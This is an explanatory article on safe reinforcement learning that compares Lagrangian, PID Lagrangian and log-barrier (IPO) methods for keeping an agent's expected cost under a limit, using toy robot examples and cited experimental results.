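# Barrier and switching methods for safety constraints in reinforcement learning

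## Learning under a cost limit, and what a hard constraint can mean

Barrier methods and switching methods train a reinforcement learning agent to do a task well while keeping some measure of harm below a stated limit. A barrier method adds a penalty to the training objective that grows as the harm approaches the limit. A switching method trains only on the task while the harm is within the limit, and only on reducing the harm when it exceeds the limit. Both are alternatives to the more widely used Lagrangian method, which adds a penalty for harm and adjusts the penalty's weight during training. These methods are hard to compare because researchers use "satisfying the constraint" to mean at least four different things.

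### Policies, rewards and gradients

In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it observes the state of its surroundings (for a robot, perhaps its position and speed), takes an action, and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent picks its actions: for every state it assigns a probability to each possible action. One run from a starting state to an end is an episode. The usual measure of a policy is its expected discounted return,

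J_R(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where E averages over the chance in the policy and in the surroundings, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of the same reward now, and a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

Most current policies are neural networks with thousands of parameters or more. A policy gradient method runs the current policy, uses the recorded episodes to estimate which direction of parameter change would raise J_R fastest, and takes a step in that direction. A small change in the parameters can cause a large change in behaviour, so the natural policy gradient rescales the gradient to measure step length by the change in action probabilities rather than in parameters. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) maximises an estimate of the improvement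 while capping the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old policies, a measure of how far their action probabilities differ. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) achieves a similar effect with less computation. It clips the ratio of new to old action probabilities in the objective, so that pushing the ratio outside a narrow band does not improve the objective.

Training thus produces a sequence of policies π₀, π₁, π₂, …, called iterates. The agent has to run each one to collect data for the next, so a bad iterate can do damage if the agent operates in the physical world.

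### The constrained problem

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the example of an industrial robot arm that learns to assemble a new product. Some of the behaviours it might try would damage the arm or the plant, or injure people working nearby. The standard way to write such a problem down is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Each time step now carries a cost as well as a reward, J_C(π) is the expected total cost (discounted in the same way), and d is the highest total allowed:

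maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

There may be several costs, each with its own limit. A policy within all its limits is feasible, and the difference d − J_C(π) is its margin. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) explain in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this formulation is popular because cost has the same mathematical structure as reward, so the same techniques can estimate both. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that keeping cost and reward separate also prevents an agent from making up for harmful behaviour with a high score on the task. This is true only to the extent that the cost function measures that harm.

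A toy problem with a single parameter illustrates learning under a cost limit. A robot moves at a speed x between 0 and 1, and its policy is just the choice of x. Its reward is 10x − 5x², its cost is x, and the limit on the cost is 0.5. The slope of the reward, 10 − 10x, stays positive until x = 1, so without the limit the best speed is 1, with a reward of 5. The limit lowers the best speed to 0.5 and the reward to 3.75. Ordinary gradient ascent ignores the limit. Starting from x = 0.2 with a step size of 0.05, it exceeds the limit on the first update, moving to 0.6, then to 0.8 and 0.9. A constrained method has to bring x up to 0.5, or close to it, and the methods differ in how often x overshoots on the way.

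### Four meanings of satisfying the constraint

In one sense, a hard constraint applies only to the final policy, and training may break the limit any number of times. This is reasonable when all the training takes place in a simulator. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves a result of this type, "last-iterate" convergence, for a primal-dual algorithm (primal-dual is the other common name for the Lagrangian approach). This means that the violation shrinks towards zero as training continues, so a run that stops early may still end slightly over the limit.

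Many theorems instead bound the average cost over all the iterates. Suppose the robot of the toy problem alternates between speeds of 0.3 and 0.7. Its average cost is exactly 0.5, so the limit holds on average, although every second policy exceeds it by 0.2. Efroni and colleagues (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, call this effect error cancellation. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, separate two ways of adding up violations over K episodes:

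weak: Σ (J_C(π_k) − d)

strong: Σ max(0, J_C(π_k) − d).

Over 100 episodes the alternating robot has a weak total of 0 and a strong total of 50 × 0.2 = 10. Müller and colleagues observe that a vehicle that has crashed into a wall gets no benefit from driving too cautiously in the next episode. They also trace the cancellations to real oscillations of the primal-dual method, so a sharper proof would not remove them. The average correctly describes one policy, the mixture that draws one of the iterates at random before each episode, but a mixture of 0.3 and 0.7 still runs half its episodes at 0.7. If a bound shows that the strong total grows more slowly than K, violations become rare or small as training goes on, but some may remain.

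The third meaning requires J_C(π_k) ≤ d for every iterate. Ni and Kamgarpour (2025) define safe exploration this way in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*. The requirement is deliberately stricter about cost than about reward. Wendl and colleagues accept poor task performance while the agent learns, but no episode in which the policy breaks the limit. A robot with speeds of 0.2, 0.35, 0.43 and 0.47 would meet the requirement, but the alternating robot fails it the first time its speed is 0.7.

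Claims about every iterate also come in degrees. Achiam and colleagues promise "near-constraint satisfaction" at each update of their algorithm, CPO, which adds the cost limit to a trust-region step. Their bound for the exact form of the update is

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2κ) · γε / (1 − γ)²,

where κ is the cap on the divergence between successive policies and ε is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's choice of action changes the expected cost relative to the old policy's. For κ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the second term comes to 140. That is a worst case and no forecast of a typical step, but a limit of, say, 25 with a permitted excess of 140 is not what most people would call hard.

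The fourth and strictest meaning is that the cost of every time step in every run stays below a threshold with probability one. In *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) consider a limit on the total suitable for quantities such as energy consumption, and a limit at each step essential for avoiding accidents. They note that holding each step's cost to (1 − γ)d is sufficient, but not necessary, to keep the discounted total within d. With γ = 0.99 and d = 25, the cap per step would be 0.25. If a collision costs 1 and everything else costs 0, a cap of 0.25 that holds with certainty forbids all collisions, while the limit on the total would allow many. Wachi and colleagues expect lower reward from constraints that must hold with probability one.

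One can also limit the total cost of each episode. Wachi and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to limiting the cost of each step, with a threshold that changes as the agent tracks how much of the episode's limit remains. Without discounting, an agent with a limit of 25 that has already incurred a cost of 20 may incur at most 5 more.

### How a feasible policy can still cause accidents

A policy can satisfy a limit on expected total cost and still far exceed that limit in some episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes a policy that incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, well below a limit of 25, and a training run made up entirely of such policies would count as safe exploration. Yet one episode in ten costs four times the limit. If a unit of cost stands for a moment of contact between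 a robot and a person, those ten episodes are serious accidents.

Trained policies behave this way too. Tetteh and Fleming evaluated five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaged the cost of the worst ten. On PointGoal1, CPO had a mean cost of 19, within the limit, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. It also made little progress on the task, with a return of 2.9. Three of the other algorithms had returns of about 25, but their mean costs of 47 to 52 exceeded the limit. The CPO figures are averages over only three training runs. Still, in all nine reported combinations of algorithm and task, the worst tenth of episodes had an average cost at least 4.4 times the limit.

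Even an optimal policy can exceed a damage limit in some episodes if the limit applies only to expected damage. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example in which each move to the left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, until the agent goes right. Under a limit c on the expected damage, the optimal policy goes left with probability c/(1 + c). For c = 5, this probability is 5/6, and the chance of six or more moves to the left is (5/6)⁶, or about one in three. If the limit of 5 must hold with probability one, the optimal policy goes left exactly five times and then right. Both policies earn an expected reward of 5, and the CMDP constraint does not favor the second.

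The methods differ in which of the four they target. The Lagrangian method targets the final policy, though many of its theorems cover only the average over iterates. CRPO, the best-known switching method, has a bound on the average over iterates, according to the comparison by Ni and Kamgarpour. Log-barrier methods target every iterate, as do trust-region methods that build the limit into the policy step. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents a log-barrier algorithm with the same target for learning from human feedback. Control barrier functions, which restrict the actions available in each state, target every time step, as do recovery policies, which take over when the agent's own action looks too risky.

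Methods often aim for more safety than has been proved for them. In their catalogue of algorithms, Wachi and colleagues list a method based on control barrier functions as guaranteeing safety both during and after training, and CRPO as guaranteeing it after convergence. They list no safety guarantee for CPO, the log-barrier method IPO or Recovery RL. The catalogue is coarse, however, and does not count the bound above as a guarantee for CPO.

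### Feasible starts, and why "hard" means "with high probability"

If every iterate must be feasible, the first one must be. Theorems usually require a somewhat stronger condition, called strict feasibility or Slater's condition, that some policy has a positive margin on every constraint. Müller and colleagues assume only that such a policy exists, which is a property of the problem. In the toy problem, any speed below 0.5 gives such a policy. Ni and Kamgarpour assume that the agent also knows one and starts from it, since it could not otherwise explore safely from the outset. Somebody then has to supply the policy. Wendl and colleagues obtain theirs from previously recorded data or from a simulator, and accept that it may perform the task badly.

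Strict feasibility fails in an important practical case, when costs cannot be negative and the limit is zero, as in "no collisions, ever". Even a perfect policy then has a margin of zero. A method that needs a positive margin cannot handle this rule as stated, so its user has to allow a small positive cost.

There remains the problem that the agent never observes J_C(π). It runs the policy for n episodes and averages what it sees. Ni and Kamgarpour work with signals between −1 and 1 per step and show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error from sampling is at most

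√(2 ln(2/δ)) / ((1 − γ)√n),

leaving aside a small bias from cutting episodes short. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this bound calls for about 106,000 episodes to pin the total down to within 1, on a scale from −100 to 100. More episodes shrink the error, but no finite number brings both the error and δ to zero.

The failure probabilities also add up, because every iterate needs fresh estimates. With m constraints and T updates, the guarantee of Ni and Kamgarpour holds with probability at least 1 − mTδ, and the one in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with probability at least 1 − Tδ. For a single constraint and δ = 0.01, both lower bounds reach zero after 100 updates. At δ = 0.00001, they are still 99 per cent after 1,000 updates. This smaller δ requires only about 2.3 times as many episodes for the same accuracy, because the error bound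 depends on δ logarithmically.

A firmer guarantee has to come from knowledge that the agent did not get by sampling. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can certify any policy as safe without structural assumptions about the unknown dynamics. If an engineer has a model of the robot and a reliable bound on the model's error, a policy that keeps its expected cost within the limit under every dynamics the bound allows is certain to be feasible. Vignola and colleagues assume that at least one such policy exists, but it will tend to be cautious. To do better, the agent must use data to rule out some of the possible dynamics, and the guarantee then again holds only with high probability. That probability covers errors in what the agent has learned, but not chance variation between episodes. A policy whose expected cost is certainly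 within the limit may still have ten very bad episodes in a hundred.

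## The Lagrangian method and its violations during training

The Lagrangian method charges the agent for cost and otherwise trains it like any other reinforcement learning agent. With one constraint, the objective becomes the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d),

where the multiplier λ, which is never negative, is the price of a unit of cost. Training repeats two updates:

θ ← θ + β · ∇(J_R − λJ_C)

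λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d)).

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, and β and α are step sizes. The first update improves the policy for the current Lagrange multiplier. The second raises the multiplier when the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it when the cost is below the limit.

In the toy problem, the robot's best speed with multiplier λ is 1 − λ/10. A multiplier of 2 leaves it too fast, at 0.8, and a multiplier of 8 makes it needlessly slow, at 0.2. The correct multiplier is 5, which gives a speed of exactly 0.5, the limit. The correct multiplier is also the rate at which the best achievable reward grows as the limit loosens. Raising the limit to 0.51 increases the best reward from 3.75 to 3.7995, a gain of about 5 × 0.01.

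### Why a single price can be enough

For any nonnegative multiplier, the highest value of L over all policies is at least the best feasible reward, because the penalty term never lowers L below the reward of a feasible policy. In the toy problem, this upper bound is 5 at a multiplier of 0, 4.2 at 2, and 3.75 at 5, where it equals the best feasible reward. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest upper bound over all multipliers and the best feasible reward. If the gap were positive, no multiplier would make the two equal.

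The gap is zero in the toy problem because the reward curve is concave. Expected return is not generally a concave function of the policy, so a zero gap is not obvious for a CMDP. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves it for bounded rewards and costs under Slater's condition. The proof uses the share of discounted time that a policy spends on each state-action pair. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these shares, and for any two policies, some third policy has shares halfway between theirs, or at any other point in between. Suppose the best return is 10 under a cost limit of 20 and 16 under a limit of 40. Some policy then has a cost of at most 30 and a return of 13, so the best return under a limit of 30 is at least 13. The best return is therefore a concave function of the limit, which implies a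 zero gap by a standard theorem of convex analysis.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes from the theorem that constrained learning is no harder than ordinary learning, apart from the relatively simple task of finding the multipliers. But a zero duality gap only means that the constrained problem and its dual have the same optimal value, and the optimal multiplier may not determine which policy is best. Suppose an agent chooses once between a risky action, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and a safe action with neither. If the expected cost is limited to 0.5, the best feasible policy takes the risky action half the time. The optimal multiplier is 1, at which every policy scores the same, including the one that always takes the risky action. At a multiplier of 0.99 the agent does best by always taking the risky action, and at 1.01 by never taking it. An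 algorithm that updates the multiplier automatically will therefore tend to make the agent switch back and forth between these two policies.

The theorem also covers arbitrary policies, while a neural network can represent only some. Paternain and colleagues bound the resulting loss by a quantity proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where ε measures how closely the network can match any policy's action probabilities. For γ = 0.99, this multiplies the error by 100. They acknowledge that most networks in use output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions, and so cannot match every policy. Their convergence proof also assumes that a learning algorithm nearly maximises L for each value of the multiplier before the multiplier changes. They tested this on a grid where an agent had to reach a goal over one of two bridges while avoiding the shorter, unsafe one with 99 per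 cent probability. When they maximised L exactly for each multiplier value, the gap effectively vanished. When they took one policy gradient step per value, which is closer to normal practice, the gap shrank more slowly. The agent learned to take the safe bridge in both cases. The result is for ordinary CMDPs; *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows that the gap can be positive when the dynamics are uncertain.

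The practical case for the method is probably stronger than the theoretical one. J_R − λJ_C is the expected return for a reward of r − λc, so any algorithm that maximises reward can train the policy. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes Lagrangian methods as dominant among model-free approaches, which do not learn a model of the agent's surroundings. The method also does not need a feasible starting policy. If the robot starts at a speed of 0.9, λ rises until the robot slows down. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, contrast this with barrier methods, which typically assume that the iterates are already feasible and may have trouble with random initial policies or noisy cost estimates.

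### How the price falls behind

The weakness shows up as soon as both updates run. Let the robot start at x = 0 with λ = 0, a step size of 0.02 for x and one of 2 for λ, and let both updates use the values from the previous step:

x ← x + 0.02(10 − 10x − λ)

λ ← max(0, λ + 2(x − 0.5)).

| Step | Speed x | Price λ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.488 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.590 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.810 | 2.15 |
| 14 | 0.695 | 4.95 |
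| 20 | 0.491 | 6.19 |
| 26 | 0.427 | 5.60 |
| 37 | 0.505 | 4.72 |

While the robot's speed is below the limit, the multiplier stays at zero, so nothing restrains its acceleration. The robot passes the limit at step 4 and keeps accelerating until step 9, when the multiplier is still less than half of what it should be. At step 14 the multiplier is almost exactly right, but the speed is still 0.695, so the multiplier keeps rising. By the time the speed drops below 0.5, at step 20, the multiplier has reached 6.19, and it slows the robot to 0.427. A second, much smaller overshoot begins at step 37 and peaks at 0.517.

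The 16 iterates from step 4 to step 19 all exceed the limit, by a total of 3.09. Choosing the starting speed carefully would not eliminate these violations, because the multiplier starts at zero and only violations can raise it. Each one raises it by α times the excess, so the excesses must add up to at least 5/α, or 2.5 with α = 2, before the multiplier can reach its correct value of 5. Multiplying all the rewards by 10 would raise the correct multiplier to 50 and the minimum total excess to 25.

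Starting with the correct multiplier does not solve the problem either. From x = 0 and λ = 5, λ falls to 1.89 while the robot is still slow, because the second update lowers λ whenever the robot is below the limit. The robot breaks the limit at step 6 and reaches 0.69.

A larger α reduces the minimum total violation, but Stooke and colleagues note that convergence proofs have relied on a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy, which allows many violating iterates before the multiplier takes full effect. The policy's learning rate is also hard to set. In *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated car with a cost limit of 10 and the multiplier λ fixed at 1 or 5. A learning rate of 0.0006 worked better at λ = 1, and 0.0003 worked better at λ = 5. With the lower rate at λ = 1, the policy remained over the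 limit. Since λ changes throughout training, no constant learning rate suits the whole run. Chen and colleagues shrink the learning rate as λ grows, and in four simulated environments this matched or outperformed constant rates with more stable training. However, their convergence bound applies to the best multiplier found during the run, and they derive their learning rates by assuming a Lagrangian with a single well-shaped optimum, which a neural network policy does not generally provide.

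### Control theory for the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues recognised that the ordinary update of λ is what control engineers call an integral controller, one that responds to a running total of past errors. Here λ is the running total of past violations, except that it cannot fall below zero. An integral controller's response lags a quarter of a cycle behind the quantity it controls. The table above shows this lag, with the speed peaking at step 9 and λ peaking only at step 20, just as the speed returns to the limit.

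Their remedy is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which computes the price from three terms:

λ = max(0, K_P · Δ + K_I · I + K_D · ∂).

Δ is the current excess J_C − d, I is the running total of the excesses, floored at zero, and ∂ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The gains K_P, K_I and K_D weight these three terms. With K_P = K_D = 0, the formula gives the ordinary Lagrangian method.

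The proportional term repairs the slow response. It adds to the price in the same update in which a violation appears and withdraws the addition as the violation shrinks, so less of an overcharge remains when the policy returns to the limit. For small steps, the toy problem behaves like a weight on a spring with friction:

x″ + (10 + K_P)x′ + 100(x − 0.5) = 0,

where a unit of time is 50 training steps. The friction of 10 comes from the curvature of the reward. Oscillation stops once the total friction reaches 20, so K_P = 10 is just enough. In the agent's choice between a risky and a safe action, the reward has no curvature, and without a proportional term there is no friction at all.

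Running the discrete updates with K_P = 10 and K_I = 2 lowers the robot's peak speed from 0.81 to 0.73 and removes the undershoot. But the speed is still 0.54 at step 20, when the ordinary method is already back within the limit. The proportional term is zero at the limit, so the integral term must supply the whole Lagrange multiplier of 5, and the violations that build it up still add up to 2.5. Without the integral term, the multiplier would be zero at the limit, and the policy would settle at a speed above the limit.

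The derivative term provides the missing warning by responding to a rising cost even while the policy is feasible. When the robot's cost rises from 0.2 to 0.36, a derivative term with K_D = 10 would by itself set the multiplier to 1.6, although the cost is still some way below the limit. Stooke and colleagues make the term ignore falls in cost so that it never slows a return to safety. They warn that derivative control can be unstable, and they smooth both the proportional and derivative terms because cost estimates are noisy.

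They tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move around an arena and incur costs by touching hazards. In most environments, the ordinary method produced oscillations or overshoot that settled slowly. For a four-legged robot with a cost limit of 50, raising the integral gain K_I made the oscillations smaller and faster until they disappeared, but also lowered returns. On a related task, a high K_I made the Lagrange multiplier jump between extremes, so the agent alternated between ignoring the cost and ignoring the task. A proportional gain of 0.25 or 1 damped most of the oscillation and kept returns fairly high over a wide range of K_I. It also reduced total violations during training in all four environments they compared when K_I was below 0.1. In a further test on a four-legged robot, derivative control removed the remaining overshoot.

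The gains still depend on the units of reward. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescale the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient, so that a Lagrange multiplier of 1 gives both equal influence. With this change, training runs with rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10 became nearly identical. This makes one set of gains easier to reuse, but the gains must still be chosen.

### Fixed prices, automatic prices and tuning

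In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) examined how much the value of the Lagrange multiplier matters and how well automatic updates find it. The March 2026 revision uses eight tasks, four navigation and four locomotion with a cost on speed. On each task, they trained policies at 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, with ten random seeds per multiplier. They also trained with the best fixed multiplier, the ordinary update and PID control at two cost limits per task, bringing the total to 2,480 runs.

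A plot of return against cost for fixed multipliers shows the trade-off in each task. The slope of the curve is the extra return from allowing one more unit of cost, and the correct multiplier equals this slope. The slope differed between tasks and between cost limits on the same task, so a multiplier chosen for one limit may be wrong for another. No automatic update was consistently best, and the ranking depended on the limit. A benchmark that reports a single cost limit can therefore favour an update whose advantage disappears at another limit.

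The first version of the study by Spoor and colleagues, from October 2025, covered four navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. The standard automatic update of the multiplier ended with about the same return and cost as the best fixed multiplier on Circle1 and Goal1, and with a higher return on Button1 and Push1. In theory, the automatic update cannot beat the best fixed multiplier once training has fully converged, so the fixed-multiplier runs presumably had not reached their optimum; Spoor and colleagues say that the Push1 runs had not converged. They also observed that the automatic runs pursued reward first and only later came back towards the limit, while a fixed multiplier made learning more gradual and cautious. The automatic update may therefore have achieved its higher returns through early violations, which a safety constraint is supposed to prevent.

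That version also measured how often training was over the limit after first reaching it:

| Task | Time over limit: ordinary update | Time over limit: PID | Best return: ordinary update | Best return: PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle1 | 44.7% | 17.3% | 46.99 | 47.82 |
| Goal1 | 47.3% | limit never reached | 18.76 | – |
| Button1 | 24.4% | 26.6% | 5.23 | 4.17 |
| Push1 | 20.8% | 2.2% | 3.04 | 3.63 |

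PID control made the multiplier much steadier on all four tasks. It cut violations sharply on two of them, slightly increased them on Button1, and never brought the cost on Goal1 down to the limit. Spoor and colleagues conclude that PID control does not work without tuning, but they tested only one setting, with K_P and K_I at 0.0001 and K_D at zero. Stooke and colleagues had used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1 in their main comparison, thousands of times larger. With K_I = 0.0001, a cost 25 above the limit raises the multiplier's integral term by only 0.0025 per update, so it takes 400 such updates to add 1 to the multiplier. PID control may well have failed on Goal1 because the multiplier rose too slowly. The failure is still fair evidence of how much the method depends on its gains, and someone with a new task has no table of good values to consult.

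Other comparisons also find limits to PID control. *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a competing method, used PID control as a baseline and found no significant difference between it and the ordinary Lagrangian version of TRPO, even after considerable tuning. On a car navigation task, PID control had the lower mean cost, 13.7 against 16.7, but a higher 99th percentile, 83 against 64. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) attributes the remaining oscillations under PID control to phase lag and sensitivity to parameters. It replaces PID control with active disturbance rejection control, another technique from engineering, and reports up to 74 per cent fewer violations. That figure is the best case, and the typical gain may be much smaller.

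### Good averages from bad policies

Many guarantees for the Lagrangian method follow almost directly from the price update. Because of the floor at zero, each update leaves the price at or above λ + α(J_C − d). Adding up K updates from a starting price of zero gives

(1/K) Σ (J_C(π_k) − d) ≤ λ_K / (αK).

If the multiplier λ stays bounded, the average excess shrinks towards zero as K grows. For the robot's first 100 iterates, with λ near 5 and α = 2, the bound is 0.025. The average speed exceeds the limit by about 0.015, and the iterate at step 9 exceeds it by 0.31. The inequality bounds only the weak total of violations, so it allows the error cancellation that Efroni and colleagues describe.

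Choosing the deployed policy at random from the iterates does not help either, because the policy from step 9 could be selected, and the robot would then run at 0.81 from that point on. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) makes this objection to guarantees for a randomly selected iterate, which hold in expectation over the selection but not for the individual policy deployed.

Deploying the last iterate avoids drawing a policy at random from those produced during training, but an oscillating method may stop at a bad point in its cycle. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) reports an experiment in which a standard primal-dual method with natural policy gradients ended on a policy that violated its constraint. The paper proposes two variants that damp the oscillation, one through regularisation and the other through "optimistic"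 gradient steps, and proves that their final policies approach the optimum. In the experiment, the second variant and PID control showed almost no oscillation.

These convergence proofs can have restrictive conditions. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* lists one earlier result whose rate depends on constants that may be unbounded. Another covers only log-linear policies, which are much simpler than neural networks, and needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ policy gradient evaluations to reach an error of ε. For ε = 0.1, that is a million evaluations, ignoring constant factors, and the agent may break the limit at any point during training.

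## Interior-point Policy Optimization: a log barrier in the training objective

The Lagrangian method has to learn its multiplier, and much of that learning happens while the policy is over the limit. Ideally, the penalty would be zero for every policy within the limit and infinite for every policy outside it. Such a penalty would need no learning, and the policy with the highest reward after the penalty would be the best feasible policy. But gradient methods cannot use it, because its gradient is zero within the limit, however close the policy is to the limit, and the penalty jumps to infinity at the limit.

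The log barrier is a smooth stand-in. It adds to the objective the term

μ log(d − J_C(π)),

where d − J_C(π) is the policy's margin, log is the natural logarithm and μ is the barrier weight. The term falls without bound as the margin goes to zero. At any fixed margin, it fades as μ gets smaller: at a margin of 0.1 it lowers the objective by 1.15 for μ = 0.5, and by only 0.115 for μ = 0.05. A small μ therefore brings the barrier close to the ideal penalty. The technique comes from interior-point methods in numerical optimisation, which approach a constrained optimum from inside the feasible region.

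### A multiplier that needs no learning

Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, add log barriers to the clipped objective of PPO. Their algorithm, Interior-point Policy Optimization, runs the current policy, estimates rewards and costs from the recorded episodes, and takes a gradient step on

L_IPO(θ) = L_CLIP(θ) + Σ μ log(d_i − J_Ci(θ)),

with one barrier term for each constraint i. (They write 1/t where this formula has μ.) The gradient of the objective is

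∇L_IPO = ∇L_CLIP − Σ [μ / (d_i − J_Ci)] ∇J_Ci.

The gradient has the same form as in the Lagrangian method, with μ divided by the margin in place of the multiplier λ. The current margin determines this implied multiplier immediately, so it rises as the margin shrinks, before any violation occurs. With μ = 0.5, the implied multiplier is 1 at a margin of 0.5, 5 at a margin of 0.1, and 50 at a margin of 0.01.

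In the toy problem, the robot starts at x = 0 with μ = 0.5 and the same step size as under the Lagrangian method, 0.02. The multiplier is already 1 at the first step. The speed goes to 0.18, 0.313, 0.397 and 0.421, then settles near 0.415. It never reaches the limit of 0.5, whereas 16 successive iterates broke the limit under the Lagrangian method.

Changing the units of cost also leaves the best policy unchanged. Measuring cost in cents instead of dollars, for example, multiplies the margin by 100, which only adds a constant to its logarithm. But if all rewards are multiplied by 10, μ must also be multiplied by 10 to keep the same best policy.

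### The price in reward

The robot stops at 0.415 although 0.5 is allowed and would earn more. This shortfall is the barrier bias. The robot settles where the slope of its reward, 10 − 10x, equals the implied multiplier μ/(0.5 − x):

| Barrier weight μ | Final speed | Implied multiplier | Reward | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.415 | 5.85 | 3.29 | 0.46 |
| 0.05 | 0.490 | 5.10 | 3.70 | 0.05 |
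| 0.005 | 0.499 | 5.01 | 3.745 | 0.005 |

The loss in reward is never more than μ. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that the loss with m constraints is at most mμ. Their proof uses the fact that, for any multipliers, the maximum of the Lagrangian is at least the best feasible reward. They set each multiplier to the value implied by IPO's optimum, μ/margin. Each constraint then adds (μ/margin) × margin = μ to the Lagrangian, so its value at that optimum is the reward plus mμ. If IPO's optimum also maximises this Lagrangian, no feasible policy can have a higher reward than that. In the toy problem with μ = 0.5, this upper bound is 3.29 + 0.5 = 3.79, just above the true best reward of 3.75.

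The proof infers that the Lagrangian is optimal at IPO's optimum because its gradient is zero there. This inference is valid in the toy problem, where the reward is concave and the cost is linear. It can fail for a neural network policy, whose reward is generally not concave in the network's parameters. Suppose the reward had a small peak of 1 at a speed of 0.1 and a higher peak of 3 at 0.4. With a small μ, training that started from a speed of zero would settle near the first peak, where the gradient is zero. The robot's reward would be about 2 below the higher peak, however small μ was.

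Part of the result still holds if returns are exact and the policy class is unrestricted. Let V(c) be the best return available at a cost of at most c, and let c* be the cost of the policy that maximises return plus barrier. At c*, V rises no faster than μ/(d − c*) per unit of cost, because otherwise a policy with a slightly higher cost would score better. The proof by Paternain and colleagues implies that V is concave, so V gains at most μ between c* and d. The bound therefore holds for the best policy under the barrier, but gradient training may not find that policy.

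The theorem is also about L_CLIP, an estimate that PPO rebuilds from the current policy's data at every update. A small gap in one such estimate does not bound the reward lost over a whole training run, and the theorem includes no result about how often training breaks the limit. As worded, the theorem also requires an optimal policy with a positive margin, which would rule out the toy problem, where the best speed is exactly on the limit. The proof, however, requires a positive margin only at IPO's own optimum.

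IPO's three inventors and a fourth colleague returned to the method in *CLARA* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2021), a paper on allocating mobile network bandwidth. They acknowledge that IPO had no guarantee of policy improvement, and they derive one by replacing PPO's objective with TRPO's. If an update starts from a feasible policy and does not lower the new objective, it can reduce reward by at most the increase in the barrier term. For one constraint whose margin doubles, this limit is μ log 2, or 0.035 when μ = 0.05. Their implementation still uses PPO's objective, because TRPO requires too much computation for large problems.

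### Choosing the barrier weight

A smaller μ tightens the bound, but it also makes the policy settle closer to the limit, where the implied multiplier is more sensitive to errors in the estimated cost. With μ = 0.05, an error of ±0.005 at the robot's final speed can put the multiplier anywhere between 3.4 and 10.4. With μ = 0.5, the same error keeps it between 5.5 and 6.2. Some of the barrier bias is therefore useful as a buffer against noise.

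Liu, Ding and Liu found that a smaller μ led to higher reward and higher cost but slower convergence. Because reward and cost each move in one direction as μ changes, they recommend finding μ by binary search, although each trial value presumably needs its own training run. They usually start with 1/μ equal to the largest discounted return. Under this rule, multiplying the rewards by 10 makes μ ten times smaller, when it should be ten times larger.

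The CLARA paper replaces the fixed weight with a schedule, as classical interior-point methods do. μ starts large to keep updates stable, then shrinks by a constant factor each time the policy converges.

### What the first experiments found

Liu, Ding and Liu tested IPO on four simulated tasks and averaged the results over ten random seeds for each. In Point-Gather, a robot collects apples in a square arena with two apples and eight bombs, and the discounted number of bombs it collects is limited to 0.1. In Point-Circle, a robot earns reward for running around a circle but has to stay within a smaller safe region, with a cost limit of 5. HalfCheetah-Safe rewards a two-legged robot for running, with a cost on speed and a limit of 50 on that cost. The fourth task, a Mars rover crossing a grid with holes, had a limit on the average cost per step.

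The experiments compared IPO with the trust-region method CPO and with PDO, a Lagrangian method given the same PPO objective as IPO. IPO reached higher reward and lower cost than CPO, although CPO converged faster. On Point-Gather, PDO eventually found a policy as good as IPO's, but its performance varied much more during training. PDO performed worst of the three on Point-Circle, and on HalfCheetah-Safe it stayed under the limit but had the lowest reward.

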